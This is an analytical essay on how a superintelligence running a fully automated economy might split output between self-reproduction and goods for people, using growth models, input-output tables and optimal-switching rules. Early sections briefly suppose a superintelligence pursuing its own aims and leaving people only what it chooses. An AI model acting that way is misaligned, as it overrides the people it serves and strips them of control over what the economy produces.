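# How a Superintelligence-Run Industrial Economy Would Divide Its Output Between Its Own Growth and Goods for People

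## The question and the arithmetic behind it

An automated factory complex that could make all of its own parts could use its output to build more mines, power plants and machine shops, or to make things that people use, such as food, housing and medicine. Steel used for one would not be available for the other. An economy in which machines did all the work would face the same choice on a far larger scale, and if a superintelligence ran its industry, people might not be the ones to decide.

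Engineers worked through a small version of the problem in 1980, at a NASA summer study on automation in space. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the study, described a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, dig up the soil and make 100 tons of its own components a year. They calculated that after 18 years of growth "without diversion to production" its output could pass 4 billion tons a year, roughly what all human industry produced at the time. If half of the output went to useful products from the start, their formula would give less than half a million tons. Freitas and Zachary proposed to grow the factory until its capacity matched the demand set by people, switch it to making products, and grow it again when demand rose.

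For a whole economy, the problem splits into two questions. The first is how large a share of its output could go to expanding the economy itself, and how fast it would then grow. Arithmetic and industrial statistics can answer much of this. The second is whether a superintelligent controller would choose that share. That depends on what the controller wants and whom it competes with, and there is much less evidence about these.

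### What the terms mean

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. It differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Binder (2026) defines in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* as an AI that can take over people's work at a price that competes with their wages. Full automation, in which machines can do every task that production needs, requires only AGI and enough robots. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes no superintelligence in his growth estimates and no new technology beyond automation itself. A superintelligence might well speed up growth by inventing better machines, but it matters here mainly as the controller, meaning whoever or whatever decides what the automated economy produces. A government, a group of companies or an electorate could also be the controller.

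Full automation also concerns production only. Parents may go on wanting a human babysitter, and that preference does nothing to slow a steel mill.

For an economy to grow by copying itself, its industries must together make everything they need to make more of themselves. Such a closed loop still takes in sunlight and ore from outside, but it needs no outside supplier. In the NASA study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) call this property "closure" and ask whether a manufacturing system can supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques that its operations require. Freitas and Zachary add that the system must also generate enough energy, control its own processes, and make enough of each part, fast enough. They report earlier studies of space manufacturing that reached 90 to 96% closure, with the remainder, such as ball bearings and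 microelectronics, to be sent from Earth as "vitamin parts".

Industry on Earth already passes this test for machines, since every factory is full of machines that other machines made with human help. It fails the test for workers, because factories don't make them. Full automation would close this gap by having machines do the workers' jobs.

A closed loop must use some of its output to replace what production uses up. A car plant, for example, consumes steel and electricity, and its presses wear out. Net output is what remains after the economy has replaced the used-up inputs and worn-out equipment, and the reinvested share, s, is the fraction of net output that enlarges the productive system. Adding a second press raises s, but replacing a broken press with an identical one leaves it unchanged because the replacement counts as wear. An economy that skipped its repairs could consume more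 than its net output, with s below zero, until its machines failed.

### Three uses of net output

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the longer series behind Binder's essay, divides what an economy makes among inputs for other industries, replacement of worn-out capital, new capital, household consumption and exports. The world as a whole has no exports, so its net output, which is what remains after inputs and replacements, goes either to new capital or to households.

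That division suits an economy that people run for themselves. With some other controller, net output has three possible uses:

- reproduction, meaning more machines, mines, power plants and factories;
- human goods, meaning output that people consume;
- the controller's other ends, such as weapons, computation for its own purposes, or very large projects.

Other ends of this kind exist today, although official statistics spread them across categories. The United States spent $1.14 trillion on national defence in 2025, about 3.7% of its gross domestic product (GDP), and its statisticians count most of that as government consumption and the rest as investment. In an automated economy, computation would be the hardest item to classify. A data centre that steers excavators belongs to the productive system, while an identical one that runs calculations the controller values for their own sake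 does not, and an outside observer might struggle to tell them apart.

Reproduction is normally a means to one of the other two uses. Few people want more blast furnaces for their own sake; they want what the furnaces will eventually make possible. We therefore can't tell from a high reinvested share whom the growth is for. Binder observes that the machines that build drones can also build houses and hospitals, and a controller seeking conquest and one devoted to human welfare might run almost identical economies in the early years.

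### Growth equals the reinvested share times V

The simplest model treats the whole economy as one kind of machine that can make copies of itself or make something else. Let V, the self-reproduction rate, be the yearly net output of the machine stock as a fraction of that stock. If all of it becomes new machines, the stock grows at rate V. If only a fraction s does, the stock grows at s times V, and output grows with it:

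growth rate = s × V

The doubling time is 0.693 divided by that growth rate, 0.693 being the natural logarithm of 2.

A convenient round figure for V is 0.8 a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* derives 0.79 from input-output tables, the official statistics of what each industry buys from every other. This assumes that plants run around the clock, as they would in a wartime emergency. The rate compounds continuously because new machines go to work as soon as they exist, so an economy growing at 0.8 a year becomes 2.2 times as large in twelve months.

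| Reinvested share (s) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Output after five years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 10 months | 55 |
| Half | 0.40 | 21 months | 7.4 |
| A fifth | 0.16 | 4.3 years | 2.2 |

If V were 0.4 instead of 0.8, every doubling would take twice as long. As long as s stays constant and below one, human goods grow as fast as everything else. In Binder's example, an economy that reinvests half of its output doubles every 20 months by his estimate, and so do the goods and services that reach people.

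Some economists write the rule with gross output, before subtracting wear. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) has the capital stock grow at the saving rate times A, minus the rate at which capital wears out, where A is roughly the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 0.9 and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. V is then 0.8, and reinvesting everything gives the same growth under either method. But saving half of gross output gives a growth rate of 0.35, while reinvesting half of net output gives 0.40, because gross saving must first cover repairs. A "50% saving rate" in one paper may therefore differ from a reinvested share of one half in another.

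The rule treats a loaf of bread and a lathe as the same kind of output, and it assumes that the economy already has the right mix of industries for growth, which today's does not. It also measures physical output, not GDP. Binder avoids converting one into the other, arguing that prices would shift too much, with manufactured goods becoming extremely cheap.

### What the United States reinvests today

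Binder writes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of their reinvestment replaces worn-out capital. In 2025, household and government consumption together made up 82% of a GDP of $30.8 trillion, and gross private investment made up just under 18%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026).

Private and public investment totalled about $6.6 trillion, but $5.1 trillion of it, or 77%, only offset wear on the existing stock. The remaining $1.5 trillion was about 6% of net output, and this share is the nearest official equivalent of s. It probably overstates s, because statisticians count new homes as investment even though people consume housing. Consumption took nearly 98% of net output, which left about $0.6 trillion to invest. The other $0.9 trillion of net investment was possible because the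 country imported that much more than it exported.

A share of 6% with a V of 0.8 would give growth of about 5% a year. That is more than double the American economy's 2.1% growth in 2025, but output would still take about 14 years to double. Automation alone, with consumption habits unchanged, would not come close to doubling output every year. Most of the acceleration in Binder's forecast comes from a much higher reinvested share.

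### Why a higher share would achieve little now

Although reinvestment is powerful, rich countries do little of it, partly because people are impatient but mainly because the workforce is fixed. Binder writes that more factories today would have no workers to staff them. Trammell and Korinek argue more generally that machines accumulate as output grows while workers do not, and that the scarcer of the two limits production. Economists call the measure of how easily machines can replace workers the elasticity of substitution. The evidence puts it at one or below, and at those values no quantity of machines makes up for a shortage of workers.

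A rough calculation shows how soon the returns run out. It assumes an elasticity of exactly one, the most favourable value in that range, and that capital earns a third of all income, about its share today. Doubling the stock of machines and buildings, with the same workers and technology, then raises gross output by 26% (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). It also doubles wear, which already absorbs 16% of American GDP, so net output rises by only 11%. Tripling the stock would raise net output by 14%, but quadrupling it would raise it by only 11%, because the last machines added would increase wear by more than they increased gross output.

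A permanently higher s would therefore make the United States somewhat richer but would not raise its long-run growth rate. Lasting growth has come from technology that makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek put this growth at around 2% a year in the developed world.

Full automation removes the obstacle because factories can then make workers. Robots and the chips that run them are capital goods, like lathes. Doubling the capital stock therefore doubles the workforce too, so gross output, wear and net output all double, and returns no longer diminish. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an industrial base that grows itself and can keep doing so over many doublings. Land and ores would still be finite, and shortages of them would lower V. But the reason for keeping s near 6% would be gone, and any value of s between zero and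 one would have a real effect on growth.

### Five views of the choice

People disagree about what value s would then take. On one view, a patient controller would reinvest nearly everything at first and turn to human goods later, when a much larger industrial base could supply far more of them. In standard economic models of saving, the share depends on how people weigh consumption now against consumption later, which would usually leave a good part of output for human goods from the start. Binder, in an interview with the research group Forethought, stressed that competition would make restraint unstable, because countries that reinvested less would fall behind rivals that reinvested more. A superintelligence with its own aims might build for those aims and leave people whatever it chose or was bound to provide. This could be a fixed share of output, or a fixed amount that shrinks as a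 share while the economy grows. Sceptics reject the premise and argue that production would still need human workers for some tasks and human buyers to be profitable, so s could never come close to one.

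## How fast machines could copy themselves

Even a controller that left people nothing could not expand the economy faster than V, which is about 0.8 a year. That figure comes from combining a theory of an economy that grows as fast as it can with the input-output table, both from the economics of the 1930s.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

The theory comes from *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) by the mathematician John von Neumann, first published in German eight years earlier. It treats an economy as a list of processes, each of which takes in some goods and puts out others a period later. For example, ore, coal and a furnace go in, and steel and a slightly older furnace come out. Von Neumann looked for the scale of each process at which every good would grow at the same rate, and proved that a highest such rate exists. The proof, which HET Website's *Von Neumann System*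 sets out, shows that there is a set of scales for the processes and a set of prices for the goods that are each the best possible given the other. At those prices, every process in use earns the same return, equal to the growth rate.

The model also assumed that labour could expand without limit and that workers consumed only the necessities of life, with everything else reinvested. Neither assumption was true of any economy in 1937, but they come close to describing an automated one, where machines do the work and the necessities are electricity and spare parts.

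### Leontief's tables

Von Neumann's model contained no data. The economist Wassily Leontief had begun collecting suitable figures in the 1930s on what each industry bought from the others. According to Binder, Leontief used the resulting tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could prepare for another war.

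The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every five years, and government statisticians use the answers to build input-output tables. Each column lists what an industry uses to make a dollar's worth of its product. For aluminium smelting, the inputs include electricity, ore and machining.

A recipe covers only what production uses up. A smelter also needs a building and furnaces, which last for years, and companion tables record these. Buildings and furnaces matter more than ingredients for a growing economy, because doubling aluminium output means doubling the number of smelters.

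### An economy with two goods

A small example shows how the two kinds of requirement determine V. Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy. Making one machine a year takes one machine as equipment and 0.2 units of energy. Making one unit of energy a year takes two machines. Nothing wears out, and people get nothing.

In a simple example, an economy has 140 machines, 100 in machine shops and 40 in power plants. The power plants supply 20 units of energy a year, exactly what the shops need to build 100 machines. The stock therefore grows at a continuous rate of 100/140, or about 0.71 a year. If the economy divides the new machines between shops and power plants in the same proportion, it still makes five machines for each unit of energy, keeps growing at that rate, and doubles in just under a year.

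Any other division makes growth slower. With 70 machines in the shops and 70 in the power plants, the shops can build only 70 a year, so growth drops to 0.5 and more than half of the energy is wasted. With 120 in the shops and 20 in the power plants, there is energy for only 50 new machines a year, and growth drops to 0.36. The highest rate, 0.71, is this economy's V.

Making one machine per year takes a total stock of 1.4 machines, with 1 in the shop and 0.4 in the power plant that supplies it. Anything that adds to this total lowers V. If power plants needed twice as many machines, the total would be 1.8 and V would be 0.56. Wear also lowers V. If a tenth of the stock of 140 machines wore out each year, 14 of the 100 new machines would be replacements and V would be 0.61.

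With hundreds of goods the chain has no end, because steel production needs machinery and machinery needs steel. Economists therefore write the requirements as a set of equations and solve them all at once:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's output, A holds the inputs that production uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the buildings and equipment that each unit of output requires. Output must cover all three uses, and V is the largest growth rate g at which it can. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, there is one such rate and one mix of industries that achieves it.

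### From two goods to 398 industries

*The AI Industrial Explosion* solves these equations with American tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set. The tables cover 402 industries, and the model includes the 398 that can be matched to a product. Private plant and equipment total about $27 trillion. The model also includes about $7 trillion of highways, waterworks and public power systems, which private industry depends on but does not own.

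All of these entries are in dollars, and full automation would change today's prices drastically. This matters less than one might expect. If steel doubled in price, it would count for twice as much both as an output and as an input, and the two changes would cancel out.

The model replaces workers by adding two industries, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 and, working almost without pause, does the job of four people. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and does the mental work of about 130 people. These are the least certain numbers in the calculation. No robot on sale can yet do everything a factory worker does. The server figure uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of how much computing would match a human brain, and plausible values for that amount span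 a factor of 10,000.

V also depends on how many hours a week the existing plants run:

| How plants run | V with free labour | V with priced robots and computing | V with both ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within current shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with realistic stops (emergency) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
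| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

The emergency row uses a Census Bureau survey of how much manufacturers could produce in a national emergency. An automated economy would probably fall between the last two rows, since robots could do maintenance faster than human crews but furnaces would still have to cool. In the model, a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however hard it runs. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, V would be about 0.025 lower in the emergency case and 0.09 lower with no stops.

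In the table's emergency case, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing reduces V by about two-fifths and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. That is still extremely fast by historical standards, but the cost of artificial workers matters. The table therefore doesn't quite support Binder's claim that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly.

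A tenfold test also covers only part of the uncertainty about computing, because Carlsmith's range allows for a hundred times the central figure. At that level, replacing each worker would require around $330,000 of servers to do work worth $70,000 a year. Since servers last only a few years, automation would hardly be profitable. Computing costs have been falling quickly, so this may be more of a delay than a permanent limit.

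Some readers of the series also suspected that chip production would hold back everything else, because the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories that take years to build and tune. Binder, writing as djbinder on the forum LessWrong, replied that chips are too small a fraction of physical capital to do this, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building more production lines. But he allowed that a broad industry category could conceal a bottleneck, and that growth would slow sharply if computing were a thousand times as expensive. The tables can't settle the question because they show what the average dollar of chips requires, and the worry is about the chips that are hardest to make.

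*The AI Industrial Explosion* also checks whether the United States is an unusually favourable case by repeating the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. With free labour and plants running as they do now, V averages 0.54 a year, which is also the American figure. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are faulty, the results range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The comparable American figure in the first row is 0.61, and most of the gap comes from the coarser tables, which average fast-growing industries with slow ones. China, the world's largest manufacturer, is not in the sample.

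### What the fastest-growing economy would make

An economy growing at V would look very little like a modern one. These are the industries that would dominate it, by share of output at 2017 prices:

| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
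| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Together they would make up 64% of output, while the six that exist in today's tables make up 10% now. Machinery's share grows sixteenfold because nearly every industry needs it in order to expand. Robots and data centres remain a small share, which is why pricing them at the central estimate lowers V so little.

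The equations assign almost no output to the industries that serve households. Hospitals, shops and homes make up much of today's capital, but they aren't needed to build an excavator. This economy would produce plenty of steel but almost no food. Shifting to it from today's mix of industries would take several years.

### Ore, oil and electricity

The calculation so far assumes that every ton of metal takes the same effort to produce. But fast growth would push mining into poorer deposits, which need more digging and crushing for each ton of metal.

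Copper is the hardest major metal to supply to a growing economy. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all of the roughly 800 million tonnes ever mined is still in use, in wires, motors and buildings, so an economy with twice the capital would need to have mined about twice as much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy five times today's size would be mining ore with 0.25% copper and using twice as much equipment per tonne of copper.

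This barely affects V, because copper mining is a small industry. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc all needed twenty times as much equipment, V would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. More realistic allowances for all the metals lower V by about 0.02.

Copper supply could also limit growth. An economy ten times today's size, built in the same way, would need about 7 billion more tonnes of copper, but geologists estimate that only 5 to 6 billion remain, including undiscovered deposits. Below a grade of around 0.1%, copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated hundred to a thousand times as much energy. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the economy would be ten times as large in under four years. It would have to replace copper with aluminium in many uses. Aluminium is abundant and already carries most overhead power lines. An aluminium cable needs about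 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much, and an aluminium-wound motor is about 1.3 times as large. Most industrial uses could tolerate the extra size.

Oil is a more serious constraint. People have already extracted roughly half of what is recoverable, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas production needed five times as much equipment, V would fall to 0.58, and at twenty times as much it would fall to 0.23. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

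Industry could instead run on electricity from other sources. At projected 2030 costs, V is 0.45 with solar panels and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power. As the two-good example shows, the effect is so large because every machine depends on power plants, so more expensive power plants slow everything down. The solar figure is somewhat optimistic because it assumes only four hours of battery storage, which is not enough to last the night.

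### Waiting for factories

A factory adds nothing to output until it is finished. This delay is a serious drawback in a fast-growing economy, because the machines that start work today were made when the economy was smaller. In the two-good example, a half-year delay between making a machine and using it would lower V from 0.71 to 0.54.

Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla's plant in Shanghai took 168 days. The average delay between installing materials and finishing the factory is about half the construction time, since builders install some materials only near the end. In its main estimate, *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment, which fits a factory that takes a year to build.

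Doubling the equipment needs of mining, oil and gas lowers V from 0.79 to 0.70, and the delays lower it further to 0.59, at which output would double every 14 months. With the same adjustments, V is 0.95 for plants that run every hour of the week, and output would double every 9 months.

The estimate of 0.59 for V may be too high for an economy that gave up fossil fuels. Doubling the cost of mining, oil and gas is meant to account for the switch to cleaner power, but the separate calculations for solar and nuclear power give much lower rates even before any delays are included. Applying similar delays to those rates lowers V to about 0.4, a doubling time of about 20 months. Binder's later essay similarly puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

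### Older methods and flimsier machines

Everything above assumes that factories keep making things as they did in 2017, except that robots replace the workers. Firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. Full automation would reverse both conditions. The third part of the series estimates V for an industry that adapts to this change using only methods that exist or once existed. Its central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

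The most certain gain comes from removing what exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. With the fastest demonstrated building times, this raises V from 0.68 to 0.88. Running every plant more like the best ones in its industry adds a little more.

Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could speed up growth a good deal. A sturdy machine might cost $100 and lose 4% of its value a year, while a flimsier one that does the same work costs $70 and loses 12%. At an interest rate of 5%, the sturdy machine costs $9 a year in interest and wear, and the flimsy one about $12. In an economy growing at 70% a year, money tied up in a machine could have earned 70% elsewhere, so the sturdy machine costs $74 a year and the flimsy one $57. Durability loses most of its value in such an economy because, by the time a 30-year machine wore out, the rest of the capital stock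 would dwarf it.

According to the series, older methods would also support faster growth than modern ones. Its estimate of V, calculated from American tables, has more than halved since 1947. For decades, firms replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital needed for each ton of steel. In an automated economy, that extra machinery is a poor investment, because robots and computing could do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. A 1947 mill with fifty robots in place of its fifty workers could then be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five robots and far more machinery.

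V rises to between 1.7 and 1.8 if the model can use the best recipe from any of five years between 1947 and 2017 and also includes the other improvements. It is 1.1 if the model counts only the removal of human facilities and the older recipes that can be compared in physical units, such as tons and kilowatt-hours.

The narrower figure is more trustworthy. Only 97 of the 398 industries have products similar enough across the decades to compare. The AI model Claude estimated the most that engineers could reduce the cost of each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates. The third part also omits the effect of these changes on ore and fuel use, so its estimates are not directly comparable with the electrified rate of about 0.4.

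Construction delays would also offset more of each improvement as growth sped up. Suppose new capital takes half a year to come into use and V would be 2 without any delay. The delay lowers V to 1.1. Doubling the machines' productivity would raise V without delay to 4, but actual growth would reach only 1.7.

### Earlier estimates

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also assume full automation but use a cruder method that does not model individual industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes their growth rate as in line with its own doubling time of about a year.

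In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson calculated that an economy with machines able to do human jobs would grow by 45% a year, doubling every 18 months. Nearly all of this growth comes from the assumption that computer prices would keep halving every two years. The model also ignored wear and let new capital start work instantly.

In Hanson's formula, the growth rate depends on how fast general technology improves (1% a year), how fast computers get cheaper (about 35% a year) and the share of production that each input accounts for. Once machines can do human jobs, computers take over labour's share and account for 27% of production, while other capital accounts for 50%. This gives

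growth = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.27) = 0.45

If computer prices stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of 4.3% a year, no faster than the model's economy grows without intelligent machines. Hanson deliberately made the cautious assumption that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. In Binder's model, doubling every input doubles output, so growth does not depend on falling prices. Hanson's estimate therefore matches the later figures mostly by coincidence.

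Copying machines produces explosive growth without new technology only if doubling the number of mines, power plants and factories doubles output. Whether it does is a real point of disagreement. Binder argues that it does because the inputs nobody can manufacture, mainly ores and fuels, either make up a small part of production or have substitutes. The evidence for this is fairly strong for metals, but for energy it holds only at the slower, electrified rate.

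### How far V could rise or fall

Technology would soon advance in an economy with many more artificial minds than human ones, and Binder expects the assumption of frozen technology to fail well before minerals run out. The announced fourth part of the series will cover growth at the limits of advanced technology. In a July 2026 interview with Forethought, Binder discussed the thermodynamic limits on physical growth and the organisms that replicate fastest. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in about two days with sunlight, water and dissolved minerals. It doesn't make steel or chips, but its growth shows that no law of nature limits solar-powered, self-copying systems to one doubling a year.

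A V of 0.8 is a reasonable working figure for near-future technology. The figure would be about 0.4 for an economy that gave up fossil fuels without improving its methods, and 1 or more for one that redesigned its factories around robots. All three figures assume that artificial workers exist and are cheap. Vasco Grilo, who shared the Forethought interview on a discussion forum, objected there that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

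The objection is fair, and it applies to the controller's choice as much as to the technology. V is an upper limit, calculated by assuming that the economy produces no goods for people, and the tables contain no evidence that anyone would want to reach it.

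## Building first and consuming later

A controller that cared only about people might still reinvest nearly all output for years. Machines can make more machines, so putting output into them now could supply far more consumer goods later.

### When to stop building

Suppose the controller wants people to receive as many goods as possible in total before a fixed deadline. At any moment, it can use a unit of output to make either one unit of goods or one unit of new machines. A unit of machines that makes only goods produces V units of them each year. If V is 0.8 and ten years remain, it will produce eight units of goods by the deadline, compared with the one unit the controller could have provided immediately. If only one year remains, it will produce just 0.8 units, so providing goods directly is better. The two choices are equal 1/V years before the deadline, because a unit of machines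 then has just enough time to produce one unit of goods.

Before that point, building is even better than this comparison suggests, because the new machine can first help to build others. The best plan is therefore to reinvest everything until 1/V years before the deadline and then make only goods. In the final stage the machines produce exactly their own value in goods, so the total after T years, as a multiple of the starting capital, is

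total goods = e^(VT − 1)

With V at 0.8 and ten years to go, building stops after 8.75 years:

| Plan | Goods delivered in ten years (starting capital = 1) |
|---|---|
| Reinvest everything for 8.75 years, then make only goods | 1,097 |
| Reinvest half throughout | 54 |
| Reinvest nothing | 8 |

Switching too late reduces the total more than switching too early. A controller that stopped building a year early would lose about a fifth of the total, but one that stopped a year late would lose more than half. The advantage of waiting also shrinks quickly as V falls. When V is 0.4, roughly the figure for an economy that gave up fossil fuels, the switch comes 2.5 years before the deadline. The best plan then delivers 20 times the starting capital, compared with 6 times for an even split and 4 times for consuming everything.

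The model lets machines switch from making lathes to making bread overnight. Suppose instead that machine tools can only make equipment, and that goods need their own factories, which, like machine tools, produce 0.8 of their value a year. An economy that starts with only machine tools should make more of them for 7.5 years, then make goods factories for the last 2.5. People would receive goods worth 807 times the starting capital, about a quarter less than in the original model, but the first goods would arrive 15 months sooner.

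These results rest on two strong assumptions: goods count equally whenever they arrive and however many arrive at once, and nobody needs anything in the meantime. In the ten-year plan, people get nothing for 8.75 years and then receive goods at about 1,100 times the rate the economy could have supplied at the start. Most people would rather have some of those goods earlier.

### The same road to different places

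In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found that, whatever its starting point and final aim, the best long plan spends most of its time growing at von Neumann's rate, the fastest possible. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (2014) quotes their comparison of this path to a "turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads". A driver on a long journey goes out of the way to reach the turnpike and leaves it only near the destination.

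The two-good economy of machines and energy grows fastest, at 0.71 a year, with five machines in the machine shops for every two in the power plants. Suppose it starts with 70 machines in each and has ten years to grow. One planner wants to end with as many power plants as possible, and another wants as many machine shops as possible. Both should begin by sending every new machine to the shops for 11 months, until the shops have 175 machines and the power plants still have 70. Both should then expand shops and power plants together at 0.71 a year. The planner who wants power plants should stop this balanced growth a year before the end, and the one who wants shops should stop it about five months before. In a thirty-year plan, the opening and closing stretches would stay the same length, and the middle would last 20 years longer.

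According to *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), von Neumann and the economist Frank Ramsey both noticed the pattern before it had a name. Economists including Lionel McKenzie proved more general turnpike theorems from the 1960s onwards. Engineers found the same behaviour independently while studying how to control machines and other systems, according to *The turnpike property in nonlinear optimal control* (2019).

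The theorem explains why controllers with opposite aims could run similar economies for years. Binder uses it to model how today's industries would convert to rapid growth. But the original theorem assumes a planner who values only what exists at the end of the plan, so it can't show that people should wait. McKenzie and others extended it to planners who also value consumption along the way. The long plans of these planners also converge, but on a path that includes consumption and grows more slowly than V.

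### A factory on the Moon

NASA's 1980 study reached a similar plan for engineering reasons. Its lunar factory design had a growth phase and a production phase, which Freitas and Gilbreath write could run one after the other, in cycles, or at the same time. They preferred to keep the phases separate if switching meant rebuilding large parts of the factory. However, they would switch in response to demand for products rather than at a deadline.

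The 100-ton seed would take a year to set up, and the study calculated its later growth in two ways. If each factory built a copy of itself on its own, the number of factories would double every year, and after 18 working years they could produce 13 million tons a year. If all the factories worked together on each new copy, the copies would start work sooner, and annual output would reach 3.7 billion tons over the same period.

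The study's comparison with the whole of human industry therefore depends on the factories cooperating. The 18 years in that comparison are also working years. The study allows two calendar years for each, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night, so the growth would take 36 calendar years.

Cooperating factories would grow almost exactly like an economy with a V of 1 per working year. If they had a deadline, they would follow the 1/V rule by switching to products one working year, or two calendar years, before it.

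### Why annual plants flower late

Biologists derived the same rule for plants that live for one season. Such a plant can put its energy into leaves and roots, which let it grow faster, or into flowers and seeds, which don't. Only the seeds survive the season. Johansson and Bolmgren (2019), in *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?*, explain that the plant produces the most seed if it grows only leaves and roots until a certain day and only flowers and seeds from then on. That day comes when the daily growth rates for the rest of the season add up to 1. A plant that grew by a steady 5% a day should flower 20 days before the season ends, which matches the 1/V rule.

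The plant version also covers growth rates that change over time. If fuel and ore shortages were going to halve an economy's V from 0.8 to 0.4, the controller would have to stop building 2.5 years before the deadline instead of 15 months. It would also have to foresee the shortages, because the right time to stop depends on growth rates after that point.

Iwasa's *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes* (2023) notes that annual plants behave much as the model predicts, making leaves until late in the season if they have good light and moist soil and flowering earlier if they are in the shade. A hormone triggers the switch to flowering. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) suggests that self-copying machines might have a similar trigger that, under certain conditions, would make them stop copying themselves and start building more complex machines.

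Long-lived plants mostly don't follow the rule. Wenk and Falster (2015), in *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants*, reviewed data on 32 woody species. A few switched abruptly from growth to seed, but most shifted gradually and kept growing while they reproduced. The simplest models can't produce a gradual shift with any parameter values, a mismatch that biologists call Cole's paradox. Models can produce one if they include either unpredictable conditions or diminishing returns. In one cactus, for example, insects destroyed a larger share of the flowers when the plant put more energy into flowering, so it did better to start early and flower modestly.

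Both explanations apply to an economy. The thousandth loaf of bread is worth less than the first, which favours spreading consumption out. To see the effect of an uncertain ending, suppose the plan could end at any time between five and 15 years from now, with every date equally likely. To maximise the expected total delivered to people, the controller would keep building until year 12.5, when the average time remaining falls to 1.25 years, and then switch to making goods for people. It would deliver about 5,500 times the starting capital on average, but there would be a 75% chance that the plan ended before the switch and people received nothing.

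Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues found the same division in plants that might die at any time after a safe early period (*Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness*, 2022). If every seed counts equally, the best strategy is to switch late and abruptly from growing to seeding, which they compare to a gambler's strategy. If each extra seed counts for less than the last, the plant should usually spend a long period doing both at once. They also found that plants should flower earlier when plants of the same type tend to die at the same time. A controller running all the world's industry would be in that position, because one failure would affect everyone.

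Insect colonies that last a single season face a similar choice between raising workers and raising the queens and males that found new colonies. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* finds that when the length of the season varies a little, the best colonies still switch abruptly from one to the other, but earlier than they would if it were fixed. When the length varies a lot, the best colonies raise both at once for a time, which protects them from complete failure.

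### Living through the building years

Leaves have no claim on the plant while it grows, but people need food, heating and medical care throughout. The controller could set aside a fixed amount of goods for them each year and reinvest the rest. Because the amount is fixed, it shrinks as a share of output. If it takes half of net output at the start, it takes less than 2% after five years. Growth soon approaches V, and the cost is mainly a delay:

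| Share of starting net output that people receive every year | Delay to growth | Total goods after ten years (starting capital = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,097 |
| Half | 10 months | 552 |
| 90% | 2.9 years | 117 |
| 98% | 4.9 years | 30 |

The last row is close to current American habits. Even then, people would receive almost four times as much over the decade as if the economy consumed everything. Keeping up present living standards would take a smaller share than 98%, because automated plants could run day and night and produce more.

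So the need to support people is not a strong objection to building first, but the deaths that would occur before the switch are a more serious one. About 60 million people die each year, so more than 500 million would die in the 8.75 years of building. A larger economy could later make up for a delay in housing by providing more of it, but it couldn't treat a patient who had already died. Even a controller that values every other good equally whenever it arrives would therefore have reason not to delay medicine and safety for people now alive.

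People also differ in how long they have left to live. Someone with two years left would do best if the economy switched to goods after nine months. By the same arithmetic, a child with 80 years left would do best if it switched after nearly 79 years. Each year of delay multiplies the total by 2.2, so a controller that added up everyone's goods would choose a date that suited the longest-lived and leave the old with only their yearly allowance. The aim of being "devoted to people" is too vague to settle the date, because the choice depends on which people the controller serves and whether a gain to one can make up for a loss to another.

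### A switch that never comes

The deadline in the simplest case is arbitrary. If the controller moved it from ten years to eleven, the total would more than double and the switch would come a year later. A controller that made a new ten-year plan each day would never start making goods, because each plan would schedule the switch 8.75 years away.

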